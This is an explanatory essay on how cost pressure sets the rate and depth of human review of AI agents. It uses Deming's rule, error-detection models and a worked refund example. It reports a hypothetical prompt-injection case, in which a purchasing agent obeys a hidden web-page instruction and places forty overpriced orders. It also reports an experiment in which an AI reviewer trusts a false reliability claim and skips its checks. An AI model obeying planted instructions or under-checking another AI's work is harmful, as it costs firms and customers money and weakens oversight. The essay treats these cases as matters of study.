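# How cost pressure sets the level of human review of AI agents

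## What human review of an AI agent is and what it costs

Human review of an AI agent means that a person checks some or all of the agent's actions or finished work, to catch mistakes before they lose money or hurt someone, or at least soon after. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed systems Pan and colleagues studied rely mainly on human evaluation. People are slower and more expensive than the software they check, so a firm that uses agents has to decide how much of the output a person reviews and for how long. Wages, queues and the question of who pays when something goes wrong all put pressure on that decision.

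An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or deciding cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that "autonomously plans and acts to accomplish user goals" with the help of tools, and excludes programs that merely auto-complete code. Unlike a chatbot user, who asks a question and gets an answer to read, someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it the choice of procedure. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, calls this delegating discretion. A reviewer may then have to check how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself.

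### Where a person can step in

A firm can require approval before an agent acts. The agent stops and shows an approval prompt, which asks its user to allow or refuse one action. This suits actions that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the examples of emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases, where review afterwards may come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent has already acted by the time it asks, the person is being notified and has no control.

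A person can instead review the output after the agent finishes, and accept, correct or return it before anyone relies on it. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about this kind of oversight most. Its known weakness is that a faulty method can produce an acceptable answer, as Passi and Singh saw in a computational biology lab. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, and because that fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, the answer fell within tolerance. Anyone checking only the output would have accepted it, and the researchers found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps.

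Going through the steps takes a long time, though. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which two presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it to check one line of output would take perhaps half an hour.

Auditing a sample of an agent's decisions afterwards is cheaper than approving each one in advance. The decisions take effect immediately, and a person later examines some of them. Any errors the audit finds have already happened, but the firm can correct them and learn how often the agent fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists batch review among the modes of oversight that firms can combine, because approving every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of actions.

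Last, a person can watch the agent work and interrupt it if needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely did. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning, and the rest only glanced at it. One developer who caught an agent going off course couldn't redirect it and had to stop it and start again. These developers gave their agents small, quick tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the findings may not hold for agents that run for hours or for developers elsewhere. The developers also put effort into instructions and joint planning before the agent started, which can reduce mistakes but doesn't check what the agent has done.

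### A running example: 10,000 refund claims a week

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), names processing refunds as one business use of agents. Suppose a retailer's agents read each refund claim and pay or refuse it. The retailer can have a person check the decision before it takes effect. The figures below are illustrative.

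| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims the agents decide | 10,000 a week |
| Error rate (p): share of claims with an error that matters | 2% |
| Time a reviewer spends on a check | 3 minutes |
| Cost of a check, with reviewers at $40 an hour | $2 |
| Detection rate (d): share of faulty claims caught among those reviewed | 70% |
| Firm's loss from an escaped error | $120 |
| Full loss from an escaped error | $300 |

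An escaped error is one that takes effect because no one reviewed the claim or the reviewer missed the error. The full loss of $300 is what such an error costs everyone, including the firm, and $180 of it falls on customers and other people. Checking every claim would take 500 hours a week, or twelve to thirteen full-time reviewers, and would cost $20,000 a week in wages.

### Rate, depth and detection

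"A human reviews the agent's decisions" can describe very different arrangements. The firm sets the review rate, which is the share of the agent's actions or outputs that a person checks. Review depth is the time the person spends on each item. The firm influences it through staffing and targets, but the reviewer ultimately decides it. The firm cannot directly set the detection rate, the share of errors the reviewer catches, because it depends on review depth, the reviewer's skill and how visible the errors are.

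If the retailer picks claims for review at random, the three combine simply. With N claims a week and a review rate r:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − r × d)

The agents make 200 faulty decisions a week. Without review, all 200 go uncaught. Reviewers miss 30% of the faulty decisions they check, so 60 still go uncaught when they review every claim, and 130 when they review half.

The share of errors caught is the review rate multiplied by the detection rate, so a high value of one can hide a low value of the other. Suppose a rival firm reviews every claim, but its hurried staff catch only 35% of the errors. It lets 130 errors through, as many as the retailer that checks half its claims properly, yet it can truthfully advertise 100% human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software, noting that a count of reviews can leave out how thorough they were,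 how many defects got through and whether the human check changed any verdict.

Random selection is also wasteful if the firm has some idea which items are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this matters. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases above a confidence threshold went through, and the rest went to a human reviewer. The expected cost of a case is then

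cost = cost of the agent + cost of a review × review rate

and the firm looks for the lowest review rate that still meets its reliability target. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. A system whose low confidence picks out its own mistakes makes better use of each review. At the retailer's prices and volume, a gap of that size would come to 960 checks, or $1,920, every week. The clinical study did take the reviewers' success rate as an assumption, so its percentages are firmer as a comparison between agents than as a staffing plan.

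### What review costs, and why the benefit is hard to see

The obvious cost of human review is wages. An estimate based on a single check, such as three minutes per claim, can understate that cost because it covers only one look at one decision. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that whenever they sent an agent's code back for a fix, they had to review all of it again, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. They also read the agent's code more slowly than code they had written themselves.

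Human review also causes delays. When a claim needs a person's approval, it sits in a queue and the customer has to wait. If the agent is partway through a longer job, every step that depends on the held action stops too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that systems suspend only those steps and let the others run, because a bottleneck gives firms a reason to oversee less.

Review also limits output. With 250 reviewer hours a week, the retailer can get at most 5,000 claims through review, however many its agents decide. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares this to a factory that adds machines at the start of the line but no inspectors at the end, and observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to check the AI's output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can undermine the core value of agents, which is that they work on their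 own. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), review quality can also drop when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

The one benefit of review is that it prevents escaped errors, 140 a week if the retailer checks everything. Review is worth the money when the agents' error rate is above the break-even error rate, the rate at which reviewing an item saves as much as it costs.

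A manager who tries to make that comparison from the firm's own records will find the cost of review better documented than the benefit. The $20,000 appears on the payroll every week, and the delay appears in the turnaround figures. The 140 prevented errors appear, at best, in a log of corrections that doesn't show what each would have cost. The 60 missed errors leave even less of a record, because a customer who receives a refund by mistake has little reason to report it, and one whom the agent wrongly refuses may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. The $180 that other people bear never enters the retailer's accounts unless someone makes the retailer pay it.

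Suppose the manager halves the review rate. This saves $10,000 a week, and the saving shows up at the next payday. It also lets 70 more errors a week get past review, which surface over months as complaints, disputed payments and lost business, if they surface at all. Because the savings are visible sooner than the errors, review can shrink even when nobody is careless.

The payments company Klarna offers a rough parallel. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised its AI customer service, and that lower quality followed. Klarna was replacing support staff, not reviewing agents, and the evidence is the executive's own account. In both cases, though, cost seems easier to count than quality.

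### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this pressure will grow, because the cost of producing work is collapsing while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. Their model ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate and gives each one two costs. In simplified notation:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

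Here i is the task's difficulty, from 0 to 1, and K is computing power and the knowledge that makes it useful. In the second line, w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome is known (milliseconds for a compiler error, years for a venture investment), and S is the expert's stock of experience. A firm automates a task when the first cost is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task when the second is below its verification budget B, the most it will pay for a check.

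K appears only in the first line, so growth in computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate without making any cheaper to verify. This enlarges the set of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy agents on these tasks anyway, wherever the firm's own expected loss from a failure is smaller than the cost of checking. They describe the accumulating failures as hidden debt because they come to light only after the time t has passed.

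In the refund example, if an agent's decision costs $1, a $2 check makes up two-thirds of the cost of a reviewed claim. At ten cents a decision, the check is 95% of the cost, and at one cent it is more than 99%. The check still costs $2, but it is now nearly the whole cost and the first place anyone will look for savings. Cheaper decisions also encourage greater use of the agent, and reviewing ten times as many claims would take 5,000 reviewer hours a week. Catalini and colleagues conclude that "rationing and sampling is inevitable".

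How much to trust these results depends on the model's assumptions. The model takes reviewers' wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, although the paper accepts that wages would rise if reviewers were scarce and that stricter liability would raise the budget. The model also assumes that automation will leave future reviewers with less experience, because it removes the junior work in which people gain it.

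The argument by Catalini and colleagues depends most on the assumption that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks. If machines could verify as well as people do, the cost of verification would fall with computing power like everything else, and the argument would lose most of its force. Their model includes a large penalty for shared errors, but they do not estimate its size. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives the assumption some support. It used AI models to choose among ten attempts at the same long task, at $1.44 or $3.92 per task depending on the model, and found claims that all ten attempts got wrong and that the AI challenger upheld. This shows that shared errors exist, but not that they are common enough to justify a large penalty.

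In the full version of the model, it is also partly true by definition that verification depends on human time. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether code passes a test, it counts as ordinary automated work, so "verification" covers only what still needs a person. How much work that leaves is an open question. For a refund, software can match a receipt to an order, but judging whether the customer's story makes sense may still need a person.

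MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes checking time as "fixed by biology". This overstates the model, in which better tools shorten the time it takes to learn the truth and practice makes reviewers more capable. A clearer screen might well cut the retailer's three minutes to two. A safer claim is that the cost of human checking falls much more slowly than the cost of the work being checked, which is all the refund arithmetic requires. The arithmetic doesn't determine the size of B, which Catalini and colleagues take as given and the retailer has to work out for itself.

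## When reviewing an item pays for itself

The retailer can decide whether a check is worthwhile by comparing its price with the loss it prevents. Factories faced the same choice before AI agents existed, when they had to decide whether to test a delivery of parts. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who began teaching quality control in Japan in 1950, had a rule for this choice that is a good starting point.

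### Deming's rule for a perfect inspector

Deming assumed that an inspector never makes a mistake. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product with a defective part inside. Inspecting a part costs k1 every time. Letting it through costs k2 with probability p, which averages p × k2. The cheapest policy is therefore:

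inspect every part if p > k1 / k2

inspect no parts if p < k1 / k2

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly 30 cents on each, or almost $18 on a set with 60 circuits. At a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

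For the retailer, k1 is the $2 check and k2 is the $120 loss, so the break-even error rate is 1.67%. The agents get 2% of claims wrong. Without review, those errors would cost the firm $24,000 a week. Reviewing every claim costs $20,000, so reviewers who caught every error would save the firm $4,000 a week.

The $120 is much less certain than the $2, though. Deming's rule assumes that the company tests every finished product before it leaves, so each bad part is eventually found and has a known repair cost, but nobody runs a final test on a refund. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the rule's logic but objects that the cost of accepting a defect is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, likewise wrote that nobody can put a dollar value on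 an unhappy customer and the business lost as a result.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Real reviewers miss things. A check prevents a loss only if the item is faulty, which has probability p, and the reviewer notices, which has probability d. With c for the cost of a check and L for the firm's loss from an escaped error, review pays when

p × d × L > c

and the break-even error rate is c / (d × L).

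The retailer's reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the items they check, which raises the break-even error rate from 1.67% to 2.38%. The agents' error rate is still 2%, so full review no longer pays for itself. It costs $20,000 a week and prevents 140 errors, which saves $16,800. The firm therefore loses $3,200 a week.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If q is the probability that the software read a field correctly, and r_H is the probability that the field is still wrong after a person has reviewed it, review has the lower expected cost when

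q < 1 − r_H − c / L

Replacing q with 1 − p and r_H with p × (1 − d) turns this into the retailer's rule. Lonkar notes that when the right-hand side is zero or negative, review can't pay for itself at any error rate. At the retailer's prices, a claim isn't worth checking if an error would cost less than $2.86, even if the agents got every such claim wrong.

Reviewers can also do damage by "correcting" decisions that were right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, counts both misses and false alarms as costs of review. If a reviewer wrongly changes a share f of the correct items, and each such change costs F, the condition becomes

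p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Even a small f can matter a lot because most items are correct. Suppose the retailer's reviewers overturn just 1% of good decisions, and each reversal also costs $120. They then fix 140 bad decisions a week but overturn 98 good ones, and the break-even error rate rises to 3.76%. The running example assumes no false alarms, so it overstates the value of review.

Small changes in the other direction would make review worthwhile again. At an error rate of 2%, checking everything would just cover its cost if an escaped error cost the firm $143 instead of $120, or if reviewers caught 84% of errors instead of 70%. Given how uncertain L is, the retailer shouldn't be too confident about whether checking everything pays for itself.

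### Why the answer is all or nothing

A manager who is unsure might compromise and review half the claims. Under the assumptions so far, that is never the cheapest choice. The expected cost per claim at a review rate of r is

cost = r × c + p × L × (1 − r × d)

which rearranges to

cost = p × L + r × (c − p × d × L)

The bracket doesn't contain r, so each extra check changes the total by the same amount as the last one. If the bracket is positive, every check adds to the cost and the best review rate is zero. If it is negative, every check saves money and the best rate is 100%. The retailer's weekly costs, including both wages and escaped errors, look like this:

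| Agents' error rate | No review | Review half | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12,000 | $17,800 | $23,600 |
| 2% | $24,000 | $25,600 | $27,200 |
| 2.38% | $28,571 | $28,571 | $28,571 |
| 3% | $36,000 | $33,400 | $30,800 |
| 4% | $48,000 | $41,200 | $34,400 |

Reviewing half the items always costs the average of reviewing all of them and reviewing none. The choice hardly matters near the break-even rate, but a wrong choice is expensive when the rate is far from it.

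No plan costs less than the better of the two extremes, reviewing every item or reviewing none, if every item has the same chance of being wrong, the firm knows that chance, errors occur independently, and the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual items. This holds even when reviewers miss some errors, as long as their misses are also independent.

When a process has a constant error rate, the number of errors in a random sample is independent of the number in the items left unchecked. For this reason, as the statistician Alexander Mood showed in 1943, checking a sample and reviewing the rest only if the sample looks bad doesn't work. Barnett (1991) works through the proof in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, but the idea is the same as with coin tosses, where the results you have seen don't affect the others.

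Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 of its 10,000 claims, carefully enough to find every error in them. It expects to find 20. Whether it finds 35 or only 5, the best estimate for the other 9,000 claims is still 180 errors, so the result gives the retailer no reason to change its decision about checking them.

A sample still contains some information about the whole batch, because it is part of the batch. Barnett was replying to two writers who had concluded that it contains none. The retailer should expect 215 errors in the whole batch after finding 35 in the sample, and 185 after finding 5. In both cases, it should expect 180 errors in the claims it hasn't checked.

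Most managers who found 35 errors would still want to look further, and they would be right. If the true error rate were 2%, a sample that bad would turn up less than once in 500 weeks, so the rate has probably risen. Mood's result applies only while the error rate stays constant.

### When partial review is cheaper

Claims also differ in risk. Suppose a fifth of the retailer's claims are disputes about missing parcels, and the agents get 6% of those wrong but only 1% of everything else. The average is still 2%. Reviewing the 2,000 disputes costs $4,000 a week and prevents 84 errors, which saves $10,080. Reviewing the other 8,000 claims would cost $16,000 and save $6,720. The retailer should therefore review all of the disputes and none of the rest, for a total weekly cost of $17,920, compared with $24,000 for no review and $27,200 for full review. Its overall review rate is then 20%, although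 it still reviews either all or none of the claims in each group.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* extends this to a firm that can afford only a fixed number of reviews. The firm should first review the items where a check has the largest expected saving, and stop when the saving reaches zero, even if some of the budget is left. Each extra review saves no more than the one before it, so the first few reviewers a firm hires do the most good. If the firm later cuts reviewers and drops the least valuable checks first, each cut does at least as much harm as the one before.

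The loss from an error also varies. Lonkar compares misreading a letter in a paragraph with turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, and concludes that one confidence threshold can't suit every field. If an error on a large refund would cost the retailer $1,000, the break-even error rate for that claim is only 0.29%.

To sort items like this, a firm needs a risk estimate for each one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) examines the effect of wrong estimates in a model where review always prevents the loss. An unnecessary review wastes c, and releasing a faulty answer costs L − c more than checking it would have. For the retailer, these amounts are $2 and $118. Estimates that miss risky claims are therefore much worse than estimates that flag a few too many.

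#### An error rate that moves

Deming's paper describes a stable, random error rate as something a factory has to achieve by finding and removing the special causes of trouble one at a time, not as the natural state of a manufacturing process. There is little reason to expect agents to have one by default either. A model update, a new product line or a wave of fraudulent claims could each change the retailer's error rate within days.

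Partial review is useful because its results can improve next week's decision. Uncertainty about p doesn't justify it for a single week, because the cost is a straight line in p and the retailer can use its best guess to choose between reviewing every claim and reviewing none. If the error rate rose to 5% and nobody noticed, the retailer would lose $22,000 a week by not reviewing. Checking 200 claims a week costs $400, which is cheap if it gives the retailer a decent chance of noticing the rise.

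SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" under Deming's rule still means inspecting often enough to know that the process is stable. Baudin shows that sampling can be a useful warning even when it offers little protection. In his example, a car-parts supplier has delivered a million parts with three defects. Inspecting 260 parts from its next delivery of 1,000 raises the chance that no defect reaches production from 99.6% to 99.7%, which is hardly worth the trouble. But if a defect turns up, it is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and Baudin would then inspect everything until the supplier fixed the process.

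A series of checks without errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks. Lonkar calculates that a firm needs about 2,995 checks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This calculation assumes the items are independent, so a firm that mostly sees invoices from one supplier's template would need more checks, because those invoices are not independent.

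#### Errors that build on each other

An agent can also repeat or build on its own mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one bad order.

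Their model of this gives a different answer from Deming's. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action when errors don't spread, and β the strength with which they do. Then

cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

If β is zero, the cost is a straight line and the choice is all or nothing again. If β is positive, every unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous, and the cost curves upward as a rises. When h is less than c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

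a* = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

or everything, if the formula gives a number above 1. When h is at least as large as c, the firm should review every action.

With β at 1.5, the formula leaves 8% of actions unreviewed when h is 80% of the cost of a check, and 78% when h is 30% of that cost. Deming's rule would have the firm review nothing in either case, because the harm from each action is less than the cost of checking it.

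Refund decisions might affect each other if the agents looked up past claims as precedents. The model assumes perfect reviewers, but it can be roughly adapted by setting h to $1.68, the amount an average check saves the retailer. The retailer should then still review nothing if β is below about 0.1, but should review 81% of claims if β is 0.5. The decision therefore depends heavily on β, which Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge nobody has measured in a real deployment.

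There is some evidence that an agent's errors get worse when nobody intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes several ways this can happen, including an agent storing a faulty result and reusing it, and a single error affecting several later steps. *Cadence* (2026) tested a coding agent with an automated monitor that intervened at fixed intervals. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without help, making the interval five times longer cut the success rate from 23.87% to 14.19%. On 145 tasks that the agent had solved alone, the success rate stayed above 88% at every interval. The monitor was software, not a person, and a firm can't sort its tasks by outcome in advance as the experiment did. Still, the result is consistent with late checks being worth less on a run that has already gone wrong.

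If errors accumulate, the timing of reviews matters as well as their number. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a job done in stages, with error building up at random between a fixed number of reviews. For a job with ten stages and two reviews that each remove half of the accumulated error, the paper's algorithm puts the reviews after stages four and eight if review takes the same effort at every stage. If longer drafts take more effort to review, the reviews move earlier.

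### What happens as agents improve

Where Deming's conditions do hold, the rule implies that a small improvement in the agents can cut the review rate from 100% to zero. Suppose the retailer's agents start with an error rate of 4% and slowly get better. At 2.5%, reviewing every claim still saves the firm $1,000 a week, so it keeps all twelve or thirteen reviewers. At 2.3%, reviewing every claim loses $680 a week, so a firm that minimises its costs keeps none.

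Customers would be worse off even though the agents had improved. With full review and an error rate of 2.5%, 75 errors a week reach customers, but with no review and an error rate of 2.3%, 230 do. The error rate would have to fall to 0.75% before customers were as well off as they were just before review ended. A firm that had to account for the full $300 loss would keep reviewing until the error rate fell below 0.95%.

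A real firm's review rate would probably come down in steps, because its claims fall into many categories and each would stop being worth reviewing at a different time. If all the retailer's error rates halved, missing-parcel disputes would have a 3% error rate and still be worth checking. If the rates fell to a third, the disputes would be at 2% and the firm would stop reviewing them too. With enough categories, the decline might look smooth from outside. The threshold remains even when a firm can choose how long to spend on a check. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), the best review time is zero until the error probability passes a certain level.

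The evidence that anyone behaves this way is suggestive at best. In 1985 Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, compared Deming's rule with several cases from industry. Practice followed the rule in those cases, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But the cases were chosen to show how the rule works, so they are little evidence of how often other factories follow it. In several of the cases, the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop.

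In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model could look up figures to check a financial brief that another AI had drafted. In almost all of the 540 separate sessions, it looked up either nothing or everything. The switch between the two was sharp and occurred near the error rate at which checking broke even, given the costs stated in the prompt. Partial checks would have had some value in that setting, so the model was more all-or-nothing than it should have been. The experiment tested only one model, which was told the costs, and provides no direct evidence about people.

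Deming wanted firms to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but he objected to firms that only appeared to have done so. He mentions a company that reduced its defect count by removing eight of its ten inspectors, and remarks that this works until the defective products come back with claims. The retailer could make the same mistake unintentionally. Once it stops reviewing, it records no new corrections, so its log looks the same whether the agents' error rate is 2% or 5%.

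## How long each check lasts and why a queue shortens it

So far every check has lasted three minutes and caught 70% of the errors present. A real reviewer can stop sooner or look for longer, and a firm can save money by asking for shorter checks as well as fewer of them. It is hard to know when to stop because most claims contain no error, so a minute without finding one may mean that the claim is fine or that the search was too short. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes the same trade-off between accuracy and time in factory quality control, airport baggage scanning and the reading of medical images.

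### How the chance of finding an error grows with time

The simplest model of a check comes from wartime research on naval search, which B. O. Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946. If an item contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V / κ)

Here κ is the mean search time, the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one. The formula describes a reviewer who searches steadily but gets no better idea of where the error is as they go. They find the same fraction of the remaining errors each minute, so they find fewer in later minutes.

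If the retailer's reviewers catch 70% of errors in three minutes, κ is 3 / ln(1 / 0.3), or about 2.5 minutes. They catch 33% of the errors in the first minute, 22% in the second and 15% in the third.

Only data can show whether real checks follow this curve. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called the assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, 28 people searched images for a target, and an exponential curve fitted their search times well (R² of 0.946). But reviewing a refund claim is different from searching an image, and a reviewer with a short checklist might run out of places to look long before the search is complete according to the formula.

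### The best length of a check

Let w be the cost of a reviewer's minute, which is 67 cents at $40 an hour. With p and L as before, the expected cost of a claim is

cost = w × V + p × L × exp(−V / κ)

The first term rises by the same amount every minute. The second falls quickly at first and then slowly. The reviewer should keep going until another minute prevents exactly as much loss as it costs:

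w = (p × L / κ) × exp(−V / κ)

Solving for V gives the best length of a check:

V* = κ × ln(p × L / (w × κ))

If this is negative, the best check is no check.

For the retailer, p × L is $2.40 and w × κ is $1.66. The best check lasts about 55 seconds and catches 31% of the errors. Checking every claim this way costs $6,100 a week in wages and lets through 138 errors, which cost the firm $16,600. The total is $22,700, compared with $24,000 for no review and $27,200 for three-minute checks. The earlier result that reviewing everything loses money therefore depends on checks lasting three minutes. A firm that minimises its costs would still review every claim, but with about four reviewers instead of twelve or thirteen, and more than twice as many errors would get past them.

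If the retailer had to bear the full loss of $300, its best check would last 3 minutes 12 seconds.

The same arithmetic suggests that cost pressure shortens checks before it reduces the number of claims checked, at least when all claims look equally risky. Suppose the retailer has only 250 reviewer hours a week, half of what it needs to check every claim for three minutes. It can check half the claims for three minutes each, which catches 70 errors, or every claim for a minute and a half, which catches 90. The shorter checks catch more in total because the first minute spent on a claim catches more errors than the third.

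### Start-up time

That argument assumes that a reviewer can find an error in the first second. In practice, the reviewer first has to open the case, see what the customer bought and read the complaint. There is a similar delay in the inspection experiment, where the fitted curve implies that nobody finds anything for about 53 seconds, and that the search then takes about three minutes on average.

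Suppose opening a refund case takes half a minute and a three-minute check still catches 70% of errors. The reviewer then spends only two and a half minutes searching, so κ must fall to about 2.1 minutes. The best check now lasts 1 minute 39 seconds and catches 42% of errors. It costs $1.10 but prevents only $1.02 of losses, so the retailer should stop reviewing. Review stops being worth its cost once the start-up time reaches about 18 seconds.

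Start-up time also limits how far a firm can usefully cut back its checks. The table shows how many errors the retailer would catch each week with different amounts of reviewer time.

| Reviewer hours a week | Three-minute checks on some claims | Equal checks on all claims, no start-up time | Equal checks on all claims, half-minute start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 250 | 70 | 90 | 76 |
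| 125 | 35 | 52 | 23 |

If reviewers have 125 hours and each check takes half a minute to start, those who check every claim spend two-thirds of their time opening files. They would catch more errors by checking a quarter of the claims properly. "Depth before coverage" therefore goes from a good prediction to a poor one as checks get shorter.

A firm that can sort its claims by risk avoids some of this. For the missing-parcel disputes, which have a 6% error rate, the best check lasts 3 minutes 55 seconds even with the start-up time, and it saves $3.20 more than it costs. The other claims have a 1% error rate and aren't worth opening.

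### Better agents, same number of escaped errors

*Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, derives the best length of a check in minutes instead of dollars and draws a surprising conclusion from it. Leave start-up time aside again. There is a threshold error rate below which a check isn't worth starting:

threshold = w × κ / L

For the retailer, the threshold is 1.38%. (Lijo also subtracts the time spent repairing errors the reviewer finds, which the refund example ignores.) When the agents' error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the true rate searches until the chance that an error remains has fallen to the threshold. The share of items with an escaped error is therefore the same for any initial error rate above the threshold.

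| Agents' error rate | Best check | Detection rate | Escaped errors a week | Reviewer hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 min 22 s | 83% | 138 | 729 |
| 4% | 2 min 39 s | 65% | 138 | 441 |
| 2% | 55 s | 31% | 138 | 153 |
| 1% | none | – | 100 | 0 |

Each halving of the error rate shortens the best check by 1 minute 44 seconds, and customers see no improvement until the agents are good enough to go unchecked. Until then, making errors easier to find improves quality more than making them rarer. If a clearer screen cut κ by a fifth, escaped errors would also fall by a fifth.

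This result depends on some strong assumptions. The reviewer has to know the error rate, be free to adjust the length of each check, and keep reading for the planned time even after finding an error. Lijo shows that if the reviewer stops at the first error instead, the escape rate is only roughly constant, and slightly more errors escape when the model is better. In an example with a threshold of 0.85%, the escape rate is 0.60% when the model errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. The escape rate also varies if the detection curve has a different shape. Start-up time keeps the escape rate constant above the threshold but makes it jump when review stops. With the half-minute start-up, the retailer stops reviewing when the agents' error rate falls below about 2.15%, and escaped errors rise from 115 a week to nearly 215.

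#### What over-trust costs

The weakest assumption is probably that reviewers know the error rate. Suppose the retailer's agents are wrong on 4% of claims but its reviewers believe the figure is 2%. They check each claim for 55 seconds when they should spend 2 minutes 39 seconds. Each week the firm saves about $11,500 in wages but lets through 277 errors instead of 138, which leaves it about $5,100 worse off overall.

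If reviewers underestimate the error rate by a factor of m but still check something, the loss per item, in minutes of reviewer time, is

loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Reviewers who think the agent is ten times more reliable than it is can lose as much as 6.7κ per item, while those who think it is ten times less reliable lose only 1.4κ. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower never searches for longer, and so never finishes later or catches more errors. A firm that measures only how fast its reviewers work will see over-trust as an improvement.

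### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo also tested parts of this model in 540 sessions with AI reviewers and no human participants. Each draft was a financial brief with nine figures about three companies. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts are faulty. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts.

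When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Returns diminished, as assumed in the model, and an exponential curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line.

The reviewer's tendency to check everything or nothing contradicts the model, though, which predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate. In 120 of the sessions, the reviewer knew the true error rate and could decide how much to look up. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of these sessions. At 5%, the reviewer checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% or more, in all of them. I calculate roughly that at 5%, a single lookup would have beaten both checking nothing and checking every line by about four minutes per draft.

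The constant escape rate didn't appear either. Wherever the error rate was 10% or more, no errors escaped, because nine lookups cover every place an error could be. In the exponential model, a search is never quite complete, so the model fits judging a customer's story better than checking a list of nine numbers.

As predicted, the reviewer model trusted the drafter too much. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, though the true figure was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. By the time values in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. When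 it did look figures up, it corrected every error the lookups exposed.

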